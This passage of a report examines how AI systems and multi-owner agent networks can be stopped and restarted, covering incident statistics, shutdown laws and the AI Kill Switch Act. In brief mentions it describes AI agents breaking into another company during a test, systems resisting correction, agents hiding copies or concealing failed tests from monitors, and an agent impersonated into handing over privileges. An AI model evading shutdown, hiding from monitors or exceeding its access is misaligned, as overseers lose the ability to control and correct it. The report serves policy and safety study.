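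Gruetzemacher suggests the same principle for autonomous robots, which would need regular authorisation from equipment under human control. For power stations, he proposes a physical shutdown that no software can override, with two people required to authorise a restart. These measures would rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a very intelligent system could not get round.

### What people have tested

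There is much better evidence for stopping one company's service than for stopping a system that has spread.

| Measure | What people have done | What is still only proposed or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a model | Anthropic withdrew two models from all customers within hours in June 2026 | Stopping copies outside the developer's control |
| Locking agents out | Hugging Face removed the remaining intruders in July 2026 | Locking out agents that have prepared hidden copies |
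| Sending a stop request | Researchers have tested single agents many thousands of times | Stopping a large group that belongs to many firms |
| Circuit breakers | Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors use them | Breakers for large networks of agents |
| Chip licences | Researchers have published designs | Licensing across the world's AI chips |
| Class 1 and 2 containment | Governments have planned for some other infrastructure failures | Use against an AI system |

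Neither of the stops in the first two rows involved an AI system that had spread widely and was trying to return. They are encouraging for the office because they show that access controls can work, but they provide little evidence about the systems that worry Gruetzemacher most.

The record of ordinary incidents is less encouraging. Perez used two language models from different laboratories to classify 1,213 cases from a public database of AI harms. In about 80 per cent of them, no person or mechanism stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but missing, cases involving agents or physical harm mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system. The 80 per cent figure may overstate how often systems go unstopped, because a problem that staff stop within minutes may never reach a public database.

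An exercise could test more of the worked sequence without waiting for an emergency. Several firms could connect harmless agents in a closed environment, hide a few extra copies, and ask a team that didn't set up the exercise to stop everything. The firms could measure how long this took, how many copies the team missed, and whether any returned after the restart. Some of the agents should try to stay running, so that the exercise tests more than how well the firms keep track of their systems.

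## Who may order a stop, and when may the system restart?

A team trying to stop agents that belong to several firms would need permission as well as skill. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that talk of a "kill switch" draws attention to the device and away from the rules for using it. He asks four questions about any stop:

1. What can people interrupt, how quickly, and could the stop itself do harm?
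2. Who has the authority to interrupt it?
3. What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
4. Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

### An escalator, a chemical plant and a railway

Anyone may press the stop button beside an escalator, because the danger is visible and a stop is usually safe. The law mostly deals with misuse. In London, for example, a person who sets off an emergency system without reasonable cause can be fined. Washington's transit authority used to avoid advertising its escalator buttons because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider died when clothing caught in the steps. After the fatal accident in Somerville in February 2026, the operator ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

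An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause a leak, and US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. Another worker who sees the danger first may have only the right to refuse dangerous work. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge order one. Expertise doesn't guarantee the right decision. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, staff blamed the alarms on a familiar fault, and a leak killed four workers.

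When a passenger pulls the alarm on a modern train between stations, it alerts the driver rather than applying the brakes, so the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage near Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm and it worked, but nobody told them so. Seeing no response, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

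### When agents have different owners

Agents that work across several firms combine these difficulties, and no one has authority over the whole system.

| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | Agents with several owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The whole machine at once | The process, in a set order | One train, which affects others | Each owner's part |
| Who has authority? | Anyone present | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers decide | Each owner, over its own part |
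| What evidence is enough? | A visible danger | A reading past a set limit | Events listed in a rule book | Mostly whatever each firm decides |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | Certified experts' | Passengers' and staff's | Divided among the firms |

Suppose the office notices wrong prices in its supplier reports, and they come from the translation firm's agent. The office has the evidence but can't stop that agent, and the translation firm, which can, hasn't seen the reports. If both firms use the same model provider, the provider could cut off both, but it doesn't know about the wrong prices.

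The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects. Its research priorities include ways to identify and authenticate agents so that people can trace what they do, which would at least let the office know whom to contact.

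### What has stopped harmful AI systems

Perez's study of publicly reported AI incidents found that nothing stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them, and it also shows what stopped the system in the rest. He had two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database using fixed instructions. He then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

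| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

The built-in cut-off, closest to what people imagine as a kill switch, was the least common kind of stop. Perez counts a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016, a security robot hit a small child in a shopping centre and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The centre withdrew its robots within days, but Perez classified the case as having no stop.

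He found no case in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have used an available one. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing:

| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical capacity missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

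One legal gap involved COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its racial skew, but nobody had set up a process for suspending it. Agents showed the reverse pattern, with the technical means missing in 30 cases and legal authority in only five. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the study is weak evidence about systems like the office's.

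The split between legal and technical gaps also depends heavily on how Perez classified harms from AI-generated content on online platforms, such as deepfakes. He counted them as legal gaps, although he accepts that platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who gave that limit more weight would classify many cases as technical gaps instead.

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the retained incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez settled the disagreements with rules he had written in advance, and decided the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed five.

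Only two incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped or corrected. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is strong evidence that a system was trying to preserve itself. Perez used the May 2026 version of the database, from two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

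### Stop laws in Europe and Asia

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to give overseers a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to "a halt in a safe state". Article 26(5) requires firms using such a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The office's report-writing system would probably not count as high-risk.

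Under the Act, regulators can have a dangerous system withdrawn from the market, and the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model, but no public authority can stop a system directly. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of December 2026, firms don't yet have to comply with either article. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

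South Korean officials have a more direct power. Under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that firms build a shutdown function, so a firm that receives a request may not have one. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no dedicated body supports it. A newer Korean law on AI, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision for funding research into how it might work.

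Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order it suspended, recalled or reassessed. Perez considers this the most complete arrangement in any national law he examined.

### California's vetoed bill and the AI Kill Switch Act

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative that the developer controlled, so it did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

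The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a stop. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if their operators offered them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These operators would have to be able to suspend particular users, cut off all access and shut the system down.

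The department could order a stop once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would qualify:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- a system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- a system's pursuit of a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

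The last two could apply to something minor, such as an agent that hid a failed test. The bill limits this by requiring any order to be proportionate to the incident. When the department wrote the rules for operators, it would also have to consider both gradual measures, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to a backup, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, a covered incident has to happen outside structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test with an unreleased model. The bill doesn't settle whether they had left the test when they broke into another company, though a lawyer could argue that they had.

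On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where its prospects may improve. Lieu is joining the House Democratic leadership, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers. President Trump, who has called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax", could still veto the bill.

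Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could act before an incident, but only by relying on a prediction that the company might reasonably dispute.

### Seven binding instruments out of forty

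Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, the two Korean laws and Vietnam's law. Three of them, the EU Act, the older Korean law and Vietnam's, cover stopping a system in operation. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or someone's right to use it.

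The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit the companies to delaying or withholding models under some conditions, but none provides for halting a model that is already running. The companies can still halt one, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but outsiders have no published rule to hold them to.

The count would change with different criteria. Perez left out laws on particular activities, such as driving, even if they let an agency stop a self-driving car. He also included one Korean provision because an order to end a violation might require a firm to stop its service. The survey supports the claim that general AI law contains little about stopping systems, but it doesn't show that governments lack other powers to do so.

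### Proving who gave the order

A rule about who may stop an agent works only if the agent can tell who is asking. The agent that shut itself down and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger failed to do this. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026) by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, which Perez cites, the stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent relied mainly on that name and his conversational tone without checking further.

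A signed command, like those Biyani and colleagues tested, would make this fraud much harder, but requiring a signature for every stop could be dangerous. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. The child couldn't sign a command, but could press an emergency stop button like those on escalators if the oven had one.

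Designers could let anyone pause the agent but require a signature to delete files, transfer privileges or restart it. The stranger could then have wasted some of the owner's time but not taken over the agent. This rule wouldn't suit an agent that a prankster could pause all day, or one running a furnace that is unsafe to leave halfway through a task. In those cases, a request from an unknown person could go to someone on duty, as a passenger's alarm goes to the driver. The system should also confirm that it has received the request, so that people don't do something dangerous because they think nobody is coming.

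When a system has several owners, each firm needs to know in advance whose signature to accept. When the office and the translation firm sign their contract, they could exchange the keys for checking each other's commands. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government's order would go to the company, not the model, so a forger would have to deceive the company's staff, who could telephone the department to check.

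### Emergency power and the danger of abuse

Perez proposes that operators maintain a working way to stop an agent at each site where a stop is possible, and that a public authority be able to order emergency stops of the underlying infrastructure. Perez would also give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence. The best argument for giving a public authority the power to order stops is that firms can't compel one another. If the translation firm refused to stop a dangerous agent, the office could sue, but the damage might be done before a court heard the case.

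Officials could use the power to order a stop to punish a company or extract concessions. The June order against Anthropic makes this a serious concern, but it also shows that a government can stop a model without a dedicated law. Officials used an export-control directive, which they have never published. Lieu argues for "clear authority and process" in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), and a clear process could restrain officials as well as empower them. His bill would require a defined incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress.

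The bill's protections against abuse are weaker once an order is in force. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and would have to obey in the meantime. The department would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that defied the order for all seven days could face penalties of up to $140 million, at $20 million a day. A company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

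Courts can't always prevent the damage either. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", and the government replaced it with another that had the same effect. The judge held the government in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because his order had covered only the first moratorium. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

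Under US environmental law, the regulator can issue an emergency order itself when there is no time to sue, but the order lasts at most sixty days. Legislators could likewise make an AI stop order expire after a week or two unless a court extended it. Officials could still act within hours, but they would have to show a court their evidence to prolong the stop. However, a dangerous system might restart if the order expired before anyone had found the fault.

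### What a restart should require

In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, without setting a date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. Boeing had to change the software, and pilots needed new training. The agency did not require the accident investigation to be complete before flights resumed.

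A system also has to stay safely stopped in the meantime. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. After a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and electricity, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes then lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canadian officials later ordered railways to keep people out of unattended locomotives and remove the handles that set their direction. The equivalent for the office is to ensure that revoked credentials stay revoked and that only authorised staff can turn the recovery program back on.

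None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when a system may resume. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve a stopped system's weights and operating records, and the department would have to verify that the company had obeyed. That would help investigators find the cause, but the bill doesn't specify when the order ends or what the company must prove before restarting. A workable rule would have to settle at least these points:

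- who may authorise the restart, and whether that person can be the one who ordered the stop;
- what evidence would show that the cause is gone, and who checks it independently;
- which abilities and connections return first, and what would trigger another stop;
- who may run the stored weights before then, and for what purpose.

Independent checks are harder for AI than for aircraft. An inspector can examine every grounded plane, but someone may have copied a model to a machine the inspector doesn't know about. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built on users' pictures, the agency had to rely partly on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them.

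When AI agents have several owners, one owner that restarts too early can undo the others' work. Suppose ten firms stop their agents because a false instruction has spread among them, and each firm has an independent 95 per cent chance of removing every copy before it restarts. The chance that at least one firm restarts with a copy remaining is about 40 per cent, and its agents could pass the instruction back to the others. The firms could reduce this risk by restarting in isolation and reconnecting only after an outside inspector had checked each system. They would need to agree beforehand on the inspector and on what would happen if a firm refused to wait.
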